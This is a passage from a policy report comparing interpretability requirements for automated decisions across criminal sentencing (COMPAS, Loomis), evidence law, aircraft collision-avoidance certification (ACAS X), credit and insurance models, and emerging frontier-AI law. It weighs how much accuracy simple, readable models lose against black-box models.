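Wisconsin's highest court was more tolerant of a score calculated by a secret method. The state accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The trial judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when ruling out probation. Loomis received two sentences, one with two years of confinement and the other with four.

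Loomis argued that this violated due process. The company behind COMPAS would not disclose how the score weighted different factors, so he could not check whether it was accurate. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took gender into account. His expert testified that the trial judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

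In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the trial judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how often the police had arrested him, and he could have corrected any mistakes or argued that other facts made the score misleading. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

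This reasoning protects a defendant against wrong facts but not against a wrong calculation. Someone who could see the facts in the four-line scorecard but not the points would notice if it listed a missed payment that never happened, but not if the lender had added five points for a missed payment instead of three.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings that the company has kept its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant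 monitoring.

A judge who reads in these warnings that a score may be too high for some defendants still does not know whether it is too high for the defendant in court, or by how much. Courts could keep using COMPAS, and the company did not have to disclose anything.

The Houston judge cited Loomis as a case where the score was not decisive. Houston's school district also described its scores as just one factor, but its dismissal targets made that hard to believe. The two cases therefore came out differently partly because of how much weight each court thought officials gave the score.

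### The case for a "glass box"

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that judges have tolerated secret tools because they mistakenly believe black boxes are more accurate. Garrett is a law professor, and Rudin is the computer scientist who criticises post-hoc explanations. They want defendants to have a right to "glass box" AI, which people can fully interpret. The government would have to justify any exception with strong evidence.

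They cite computer science research in which interpretable models match or outperform black boxes. They expect black boxes to do particularly badly in criminal justice, where records contain many errors and may reflect existing racial disparities. If a lawyer can see that a tool counted an arrest that never happened, she can have the score corrected.

Figures in the Loomis judgment give some support to the argument that a simple model could match COMPAS. One review cited there found that COMPAS's predictive accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.73 across several studies. If 0.5 is chance, as on the scale used for the credit models, a simple model would not have to be very good to match COMPAS. But the judgment contains no direct comparison between the two.

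Garrett and Rudin also describe how a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of a program for analysing mixtures of DNA. Concerns about its accuracy emerged, and the city stopped using it. In 2019 another judge ruled that a court had been wrong to rely on the program and suggested reviewing convictions that had resulted from it. This is good evidence for disclosure but weaker evidence for requiring interpretable models, because the experts needed access to the program, which a law like Idaho's could provide.

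Other courts have accepted the case for secrecy. A Pennsylvania appeals court refused to let independent scientists review similar DNA software, reasoning that the company could not sell it if it were available for free. New York's highest court accepted a program that validation studies had found reliable, although its developer had taken part in many of those studies. The court expected the defence to show a specific need for access. Garrett and Rudin reply that such rulings too readily assume that the tools are accurate.

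The proposal suits some tools better than others. A risk score uses a short list of facts about a person, which fits easily into a table. Facial recognition starts from an image, so a readable model may be much harder to build. Garrett and Rudin's presumption allows exceptions, so its effect would depend on how much extra accuracy a court demanded before accepting a black box. A readable tool can still be unfair. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a points table based on arrests will reproduce the disparity, though the defence can see which line is responsible.

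### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

US federal courts already require expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. The law is less clear when nobody calls an expert, for example if a police officer testifies to a facial recognition match without knowing how the program works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (summarised in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

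A committee of the federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, published in August 2025, applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no need for a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts.

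The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then prepared a narrower draft that refers to "artificial intelligence". Anyone offering AI output would have to show that it is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and would normally need an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

According to the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show that it has a low error rate. The draft therefore favours explainable systems but also allows a route based on performance, like the one the FDA offers for medical devices. The draft would not have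 helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technology experts before publishing the new draft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project, partly because of the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

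## Aircraft software: certifying a fixed artifact produced by a computer

Aviation authorities examine an aircraft's software before the aircraft carries passengers, whereas courts usually examine an algorithm after it has affected someone. The authorities' standard method assumes that engineers wrote every part of the program to meet a stated requirement. But in the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, a computer worked out the advice that pilots receive, and the aircraft carries only a fixed table of the results. This closely parallels the proposal to use frontier models to design artifacts but not in individual decisions.

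### Tracing code to requirements

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the industry standard DO-178C for airborne software. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that the objectives have been met. The FAA treats following the standard as an acceptable way to comply with its safety regulations, but not the only one.

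Suppose a warning must sound if airspeed is below 120 knots and the flaps are up. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which lines implement which requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure which lines the tests ran. If no test reached a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here. The warning should sound at 110 knots with flaps up, but not at 130 knots with flaps up or at 110 knots with flaps down.

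Neural networks fit this method badly. A small one may contain 13,000 learned numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. The program that runs the network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, so a handful of tests could run every line and still reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, notes that breaking down requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, which depends on the training data.

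### Computing the advice in advance

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its logic as a large collection of rules whose general steps are fairly simple but whose details are very complex. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended on a controller's instructions, and the rules did not reverse the advice to the second. Engineers later changed the rules to cover that case.

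ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. Its designers first define the possible states of an encounter, such as the aircraft's relative altitude, their speeds and the time left. They estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state after a given piece of advice, allowing for pilots who respond late. They also set a large cost for a near collision and small costs for alerting the pilots or reversing earlier advice. A program then finds the cheapest advice for every state by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards:

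Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ].

Here Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left, and c(a) is the cost of giving advice a. The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, and P is the probability of that state.

A toy version needs only a few altitude levels. Ending on the same level as the other aircraft carries a penalty of 1,000, and each step with an alert adds 20. Without an alert, the aircraft has a 60% chance of staying on its level and a 20% chance each of drifting up or down by one. With an alert, it has an 80% chance of moving one level in the advised direction, a 10% chance of moving two and a 10% chance of not moving. The table gives the lowest expected penalty and the advice that achieves it.

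| Steps left | Same level | One level apart | Two levels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120: climb or descend | 20: move away | 0: no alert |
| 2 | 48: climb or descend | 22: move away | 4: no alert |
| 3 | 37.6: no alert | 23.6: no alert | 6.8: no alert |

When the aircraft are on the same level with one step left, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 for giving no alert and 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120 for alerting. With three steps left, it is 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 22 = 37.6 for waiting and 20 + 0.1 × 48 + 0.8 × 22 + 0.1 × 4 = 42.8 for alerting, so the program delays the alert in case the aircraft drift apart by themselves. The real optimizer also delayed some alerts for aircraft at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

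The real problem may need as many as 10 million states. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The optimizer runs only on the ground. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second, looks up the costs in the table and gives the advice with the lowest cost. Kochenderfer and colleagues planned for authorities to certify the table and for manufacturers to install it. An update would mean loading a new table without changing any code, and between updates the table stays fixed, like a locked medical model.

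The developers tested the table mainly in simulation. They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, generated others from a statistical model of US airspace, and added unusually difficult cases. Compared with TCAS, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% and the number of alerts by 40%. But it gave 38% more alerts to aircraft approaching parallel runways. The developers attributed this to their model of how aircraft move, which had not included such approaches. Later tests covered billions of simulated flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, an article from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts.

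RTCA, the US standards body that publishes DO-178C, issued a standard for the airliner version in 2018. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the tables for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, as certified too.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu can also advise turns to the left or right, which requires a much larger table. The table used in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) covered 120 million states and scored five possible pieces of advice for each. These 600 million scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, and the researchers estimated that they had to be compressed to under 120 megabytes for older aircraft computers. A decision tree of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than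 6% of states. A neural network of 2.4 megabytes reproduced the scores more accurately than the tree and did better than the table on most measures in simulation.

But the network was harder to check. A table has a finite number of entries, whereas a network accepts any distance or angle, so simulated encounters cannot rule out a bad answer between the tested inputs. Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) found a way to prove some properties for every input, which they described in *Reluplex*. They studied a version that divided the work among 45 networks of 300 units each. Each unit outputs its weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic, and standard methods can determine whether any input would violate a given rule. However, 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. The method avoids checking most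 of them by considering a unit's two cases separately only when it cannot settle the question otherwise.

The program took almost eight hours in total to prove that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" in a specified range of cases where another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Some checks ran out of time, and one found an input for which a network contradicted the table. Tools have since become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the fastest tools answered many questions about these networks in under three seconds.

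A proof about a single answer does not show that the aircraft will stay apart, because the system issues new advice every second and an aircraft takes time to turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from possible collisions to check whether the networks' advice could lead to one. They found collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The networks were a prototype, and no one has shown that the certified tables have the same fault. But Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) note in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that many safety analyses of TCAS and ACAS X assumed severe restrictions on how the other aircraft flies, which limits what those analyses show.

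Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the table advised no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it advised one. Some of the disagreement may come from later changes to the tables, because the networks were trained on an early prototype. Julian and colleagues had found 90% to 94% agreement on turns when they compared a network with the table it was trained on.

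### A table that people can test but not understand

Boniol and colleagues also shrank the tables without approximating them, using binary decision diagrams. These represent a table as a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and merge any branches that lead to the same answers. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to less than 3. Part of the reduction came from leaving out the scores, so the diagrams cannot yet handle several intruders at once. The researchers turned the diagrams into a program and checked its advice against every entry in the tables. The program has about 1.5 million lines, so this check is far more informative than reading the code would be.

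The original tables are no easier to read. They cover about 450 million states, which would take a person 14 years to read at one per second without sleeping. A single decision is simple to follow, because the reader only has to find the right state and compare five costs. But someone who had checked every entry might still not know what the tables do in general.

Boniol and colleagues checked the full tables against ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks, and four of the properties failed in at least one table. Under one of these, for example, the system should never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, but two tables contain such advice for some states where the previous advice was a gentle turn. Exhaustive checking can find disagreements like this that people miss, but it cannot settle whether the tables or the expectations should count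 as correct, a question Boniol and colleagues raise.

The table can therefore be inspected, but it is not an interpretable model. People can understand how it was produced, because it was computed from far fewer costs and probabilities than it has entries. The developers used these inputs to explain the extra alerts near parallel runways. If a frontier model wrote a table directly, reviewers might have no such explanation and would have to rely on testing the entries. ACAS X is also evidence that strict safety regulation does not always favour readable designs. Its developers replaced written rules with a table that nobody can understand as a whole, and the table did better in simulation.

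### European and US rules for machine learning

EASA has published more detailed plans for machine learning than most other aviation regulators. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA accepts that existing assurance methods do not suit learned models. It proposes "learning assurance", in which a developer shows that the training data are correct and representative, that the model works on data not used in training, and that the model remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions.

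The paper also calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". Engineers, authorities and accident investigators need information about how the model works, while a pilot needs to know, in time to act, how it reached a particular result. EASA recognises that developers may be unable to explain a model fully, and instead of banning such models it asks developers to deal with the remaining risk in other ways.

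For now, the stricter limit is on where developers can use learned models. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA says it will initially reject models trained on labelled examples at levels A and B, and accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards AI based on explicit knowledge. This suggests demanding assurance rules can change what companies build, though EASA does not say how many applicants have made that choice.

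None of this is yet a binding rule for machine learning. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in aviation. A second proposal, due in 2026, would add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and operations with no human present. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers still have no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

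The FAA still relies on its 2017 guidance for conventional software, although a company may propose another way to show that a learned model is safe. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes models that do not change after training from models that keep learning in service, and favours introducing AI in small steps. European and US industry groups are working on a joint standard for machine learning.

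EASA has also considered AI that helps to build or maintain aircraft without flying on them. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says that such a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that engineers can rely on it) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If engineers rely on unverified output for safety-related work, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. So a company could use a frontier model to write a collision-avoidance table without qualifying the model, but only if it could independently verify that the table was right.

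## How the mandates compare, and what simple models cost in accuracy

Regulators and courts in all seven fields want someone to be able to understand automated decisions, but they differ on who that should be and what happens if that person can't.

| Field | What must be intelligible | To whom | When | Penalty | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | The main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | After the decision | Action by regulators or a lawsuit by the applicant | Most lenders combine limits on the model with explanation tools |
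| Euro-area bank capital | How the model grades borrowers, and why its factors make economic sense | The supervisor and the bank's own reviewers | Mostly before use | No permission to use the model | Mostly regression |
| US insurance rates | The tariff and the reason for each variable | State regulators | Before or soon after use, depending on the state | Objection to the rates or refusal | Mostly GLMs, with some machine learning |
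| US medical software | The basis of a recommendation, if the developer wants to avoid FDA review | The clinician | During use | The developer needs FDA authorization | Unknown for exempt software; black boxes are common among authorized devices |
| EU data protection | How a company used one person's data | That person, or a court if there are trade secrets | After the decision | An order to disclose | SCHUFA published a points table, perhaps for other reasons |
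| Courts and public agencies | Usually the calculation behind a score | The person affected | Usually after the decision | A court may overturn the policy or decision | Houston gave up its secret scores; Wisconsin allowed COMPAS |
| Aircraft software | How the code meets each requirement | Certification authorities | Before use | No certification | ACAS X uses a fixed table; EASA keeps learned models out of the most critical functions |

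The table leaves out the EU's AI Act because its main duties for high-risk systems have not started.

### Review before use

Banks in the euro area and insurers in the United States mostly use regression in the models they show to regulators. US lenders, who have to give reasons only after a refusal, use a wider range of methods. The comparison is clearest within European banks, which used machine learning to decide whom to lend to but rarely to calculate capital, for which they need approval.

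Medical devices and aircraft do not fit this pattern. The FDA reviews devices before companies sell them, and it has authorized many that use deep neural networks. Aviation also has very strict prior review, yet ACAS X replaced written rules with a table that nobody can understand as a whole.

The difference seems to lie in what the reviewer asks. The ECB and US insurance reviewers want to know why a factor should affect risk. A company can answer fairly briefly for a regression but has much more to explain for boosted trees. The FDA mainly asks how well a device performs, which a developer can test as easily for a neural network as for a points table. Prior review probably keeps models simple only when reviewers ask how the model works.

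Even for this narrower claim, the evidence is confounded. Capital and insurance models use tabular customer data, on which regression often does well, while many medical devices analyze images. Banks are cautious and had used regression for decades, and many home insurers saw no business case for AI. A better test would compare the models that one insurer files in states that require prior approval with those it files in states where it can charge new rates without waiting for approval. The staff and much of the data would be the same. But the insurer might file the same model everywhere to save effort, and the strictest state's rules would then affect the models filed in the other states.

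Rules that apply after a decision can also change which models an organisation uses if the consequences are serious. Houston's school district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not check. Under US credit law, both applicants and regulators can sue, according to FinRegLab, but an applicant who has only her own letter from the lender will rarely know that the reasons in it are wrong.

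### The market for explanations

A lender that must give reasons for its decisions but wants to keep a black-box model needs a tool that produces those reasons. Seven companies supplied such tools for the FinRegLab and Stanford tests. FICO, whose credit scores many US lenders use, cites the duty to send notices as a reason lenders need explanations of AI models. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) mentions explainable AI technology from the credit bureau Equifax and the bank Wells Fargo, and notes that both companies kept their models secret.

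The same paper describes how confusing such explanations can be. A credit agency may praise a consumer for using little of her credit and also warn her that having fewer than five accounts makes her look risky. She can't tell whether opening another account would help.

Rudin gives an economic reason why vendors prefer explaining a black box to replacing it. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but customers could copy a three-line rule. Vendors can also sell explanations if the law accepts them, but they may have very little to sell if it requires a public, readable model.

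Duties to give reasons after a decision are only one source of demand for these tools. The ECB expects banks to use them for complex capital models, and Montana asked an insurer for plots of Shapley values. Any rule that accepts a complex model with an explanation will create some demand. Lenders would also buy some tools without a legal duty. FinRegLab reports that some lenders monitor how often each reason appears in their notices, because a sudden shift may mean that the applicants or the model's performance has changed.

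### Explaining with a surrogate or deploying it

Lenders tried to explain refusals with linear surrogates but found the surrogates too inaccurate. They also now make less use of LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single case. Insurance researchers built surrogates to set prices directly and lost little accuracy on average.

In the two-input credit example, the linear surrogate is inaccurate as an explanation of the complex model, but it can explain a decision accurately if the lender uses it to decide. For an applicant with high balances and a long history, the surrogate put the risk at 8% instead of the complex model's 6%, and it overstated the effect of her balances on the complex model's estimate. If the lender decides with the surrogate, it will refuse her, because it accepts only applicants below 8%, and a letter giving her balances as the reason will be accurate. The decision will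 be worse, however, because she would have received the loan under the complex model.

A deployed surrogate therefore has to make good decisions of its own. Researchers built neural networks to replace the ACAS Xu tables, but Bak and Tran found that an early prototype could lead to collisions.

The comparison between lending and insurance is also uneven. The lenders used plain linear regressions, while the insurance researchers grouped values carefully and added terms for combinations of variables, which may explain part of their models' success. The insurance researchers also worked with public data, not tariffs that insurers had used.

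### When a ban on complex models is the worse rule

The main objection to requiring interpretable models is that they may predict less well than complex ones. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when this loss of accuracy makes a ban on complex models worse than a rule about explanations.

In the paper's setup, a lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. A regulator has a slightly different goal, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or better predictions for a recession. She cannot read a complex model, so she can either ban it and allow only a linear formula with a few facts, or allow it and check a simple description of it. That description is a regression of the model's predictions on a few facts. She can require particular coefficients in the regression, but the lender chooses everything the regression does not capture.

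Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the two-input example are equally common, and the regulator wants lenders to use the risks in that example because they allow for a recession. Lender A agrees with her except about people with high balances and a short history, whose risk it puts at 11% instead of 15%. Lender B puts that group's risk at 5%. The last column of the table shows the average squared difference from the regulator's figures.

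| Model | Low balances, long history | Low balances, short history | High balances, long history | High balances, short history | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's preference | 4% | 5% | 6% | 15% | 0 |
| Simple formula | 2% | 7% | 8% | 13% | 4 |
| Lender A, no rule | 4% | 5% | 6% | 11% | 4 |
| Lender A, explanation rule | 3% | 6% | 7% | 14% | 1 |
| Lender B, no rule | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 25 |
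| Lender B, explanation rule | 1.5% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 6.25 |

A ban gives an error of 4 with either lender, because a formula that adds separate effects for balances and history cannot reproduce the jump to 15%. Under the explanation rule, the regulator requires the same average risk as in her own model and the same average effects, 6 points for high balances and 5 for a short history. This rule works better than a ban for Lender A and worse for Lender B. The two rules are equally good when the lender understates the risk of the last group by 8 points.

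More generally, if both rules use the same facts, the explanation rule is better when

min E[(L(x) − R(x) − β·s)²] < min E[(R(x) − β·s)²].

L(x) and R(x) are the predictions that the lender and the regulator prefer for applicant x, s is the list of facts in the description (plus a constant), and E is the average over applicants. On each side, β is the set of weights that makes the average smallest. The left side measures how much of the disagreement the description misses, and the right side measures how much of the regulator's preferred model a simple formula misses. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess conclude that a ban is worse unless the disagreement is about as large and complicated as the prediction problem.

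A ban is also harmful if the two sides agree about each person's risk but care about different populations. For example, a hospital may have older patients than the company that developed its software. A flexible model can be accurate for both groups, while a simple one has to compromise between them.

The regulator's choice of facts also matters. A general explanation uses the facts that best summarise the model's predictions, while a targeted explanation uses those that best predict where the lender and the regulator disagree. If the regulator is worried about racial disparities, these are the facts most closely associated with race, even if they predict repayment poorly.

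All this assumes that the regulator knows what she wants the model to predict and gets an accurate description of it. That assumption did not hold for the pneumonia model, because its developers did not know in advance to check how it treated asthma. They found the problem by reading rules learned from the same data, and a targeted explanation could easily have missed it.

### The results on credit data

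Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the two rules on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their black box was a boosted model with 518 inputs, and their simple model was a linear regression with five inputs. The explanations also used five. The simulated lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The table shows how much higher the approval rate was for majority applicants than for minority applicants.

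| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Squared error in predicting repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no rule | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Black box, general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Black box, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With a targeted explanation, the black box almost eliminated the gap and still predicted repayment better than either simple model. A second test simulated a recession in which everyone lenders had recently rejected would default. The regulator's preferred simple model approved 67.7% of those who would default, while the black box with a targeted explanation approved 63.5%. The black box also approved slightly more of the people who would repay.

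This is good evidence against restricting lenders to a linear formula with five facts. It is much weaker evidence against the scorecards and regressions that lenders use, which can have dozens of inputs and assign different points to each range of an input's values. The results were similar when the explanations used ten facts, but a serious test of an interpretability mandate would compare the black box with the best interpretable model.

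### How much accuracy simple models lose

A 2018 competition came closer to such a test. FICO supplied real credit data and asked contestants for accurate, explainable models. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the task was to build a black box and explain it, but one team submitted an interpretable model instead.

The team came from Duke University, where Rudin works. Its model sorted 23 facts about each applicant into ten small scorecards on subjects such as late payments and length of credit history, then combined the results. On about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, it ranked applicants at least as well as boosted trees and neural networks, scoring about 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Preparing the data well mattered more than the choice of model, since every method improved when the team divided each number into ranges.

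Another contestant's model, a set of a few yes-or-no rules, scored only about 0.62, partly because such rules sort people into two groups and cannot rank them within each group. The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model therefore depends heavily on how simple the law requires the model to be.

Rudin argues that a readable model can lead to better predictions. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. The researchers gained much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. Complex models can also lose accuracy in everyday use. If staff have to enter 130 facts by hand and make a mistake in 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 4% if they enter only four facts.

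Larger studies of lending do find that simple models are less accurate. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, compared boosted trees with logistic regression, using credit bureau data on people who had opened accounts in 2018 and 2019. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, the trees rated the defaulter as riskier 88.3% of the time, and the regression did so 86.5% of the time.

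That small difference affects many people. If a lender accepted only applicants with a predicted risk below 3%, switching from the regression to the trees would raise its approval rate from 65.2% to 67.7%, and fewer of the people it approved would default. The approval rate rose by 3.5 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants and by 2.5 points for white applicants. At higher risk limits, the increase in approvals shrank or disappeared, but using the trees still led to fewer approvals of people who later defaulted.

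These figures probably overstate how much accuracy would be lost under a mandate. Many lenders place limits on their trees to make them easier to explain, but Zhao and Cochran did not. They also compared the trees with logistic regression, which is not the most accurate interpretable model. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the study.

### Recent benchmarks

A stronger alternative is an additive model with pairs, or GA2M, which adds up the effects of a curve for each input and a surface for each pair of inputs. In the two-input credit example, a surface for balances and history would reproduce all four risks exactly.

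Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a GA2M they had designed. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 tabular data sets. For 40 of these data sets, they also excluded a region of the data from training and tested the models on it. The GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. This matters for lenders whose applicants change over time. But the test relied on the relationship between inputs and outcomes staying the same, which may not be true in a recession.

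A GA2M can also become too large to read. The 23 inputs in the FICO data form 253 possible pairs, and the 518 inputs in the Blattner, Nelson and Spiess study form 133,903. A law that approved all additive models would allow some that nobody could follow, unless it also limited the number of terms. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version of the model without pairs did worse.

A regulator would also struggle to choose one approved method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular data sets. The best at predicting amounts were explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories, such as "will repay" and "will default", so developers would need to try several.

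The best black boxes have improved. Tabular foundation models learn from large numbers of mostly artificial tables, then use examples from a new table to make predictions for it. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults. The newest foundation models did best on average, with the largest advantage when there were few records or few defaults. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 data sets, compared with 0.828 for boosted trees.

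An interpretable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best black box. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes TabPFN's processing as opaque, but also reports some interpretable structure inside the model. A ban on models like TabPFN would most hurt banks with few past defaults to learn from, because those banks would benefit most from using them.

### Why images and text are harder

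Simple models often do well on tabular data because people have already chosen meaningful facts to record, such as whether a borrower missed a payment in the past year. The model does not have to work out from raw material which facts matter. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives this as the reason most methods perform almost equally well on data like FICO's.

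*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when many inputs interact. In a mammogram, for example, a pixel means almost nothing by itself. An additive model could give each pixel a fixed effect, but if the patient stood slightly to one side, the same lump would cover different pixels and get a different score. The model has to recognise an edge or a shape wherever it appears, which depends on many pixels at once. Text has a similar problem, because "not" can reverse the meaning of a word several places later. Neural networks learn useful combinations of inputs, but people find those combinations hard to read.

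Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but the mammography model that compares lumps with stored examples is only partly interpretable.

Regulators have asked for readable models mainly in lending and insurance, where such models lose relatively little accuracy, so their success there is weaker evidence about fields that depend on images or text. Readable models may also lose more accuracy within lending if lenders start to use text. Baesens and colleagues describe research that predicts credit risk from written text. A lender could have a neural network turn the text into a score and put that score into an ordinary scorecard, but this would create the same problem as the opaque vendor scores in insurance.

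## Whether a similar rule could govern frontier AI

Frontier models work mostly with text, images and code, for which readable replacements are hardest to build. The EU and California have binding laws on these models, and the US federal government has a voluntary framework. All three mainly concern dangerous abilities and what developers do about them. The two laws' rules for frontier models don't require interpretability, and neither does the executive order behind the US framework.

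### What frontier AI law demands in late 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the documentation must include the model's architecture and how many parameters, or learned numbers, it has. A regulator can't tell from the number of parameters what any of them does.

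Providers of the most advanced models must also test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk that a developer has to consider. One of its example safety measures is a technique that gives "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. But the developer may choose other measures and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can demand access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

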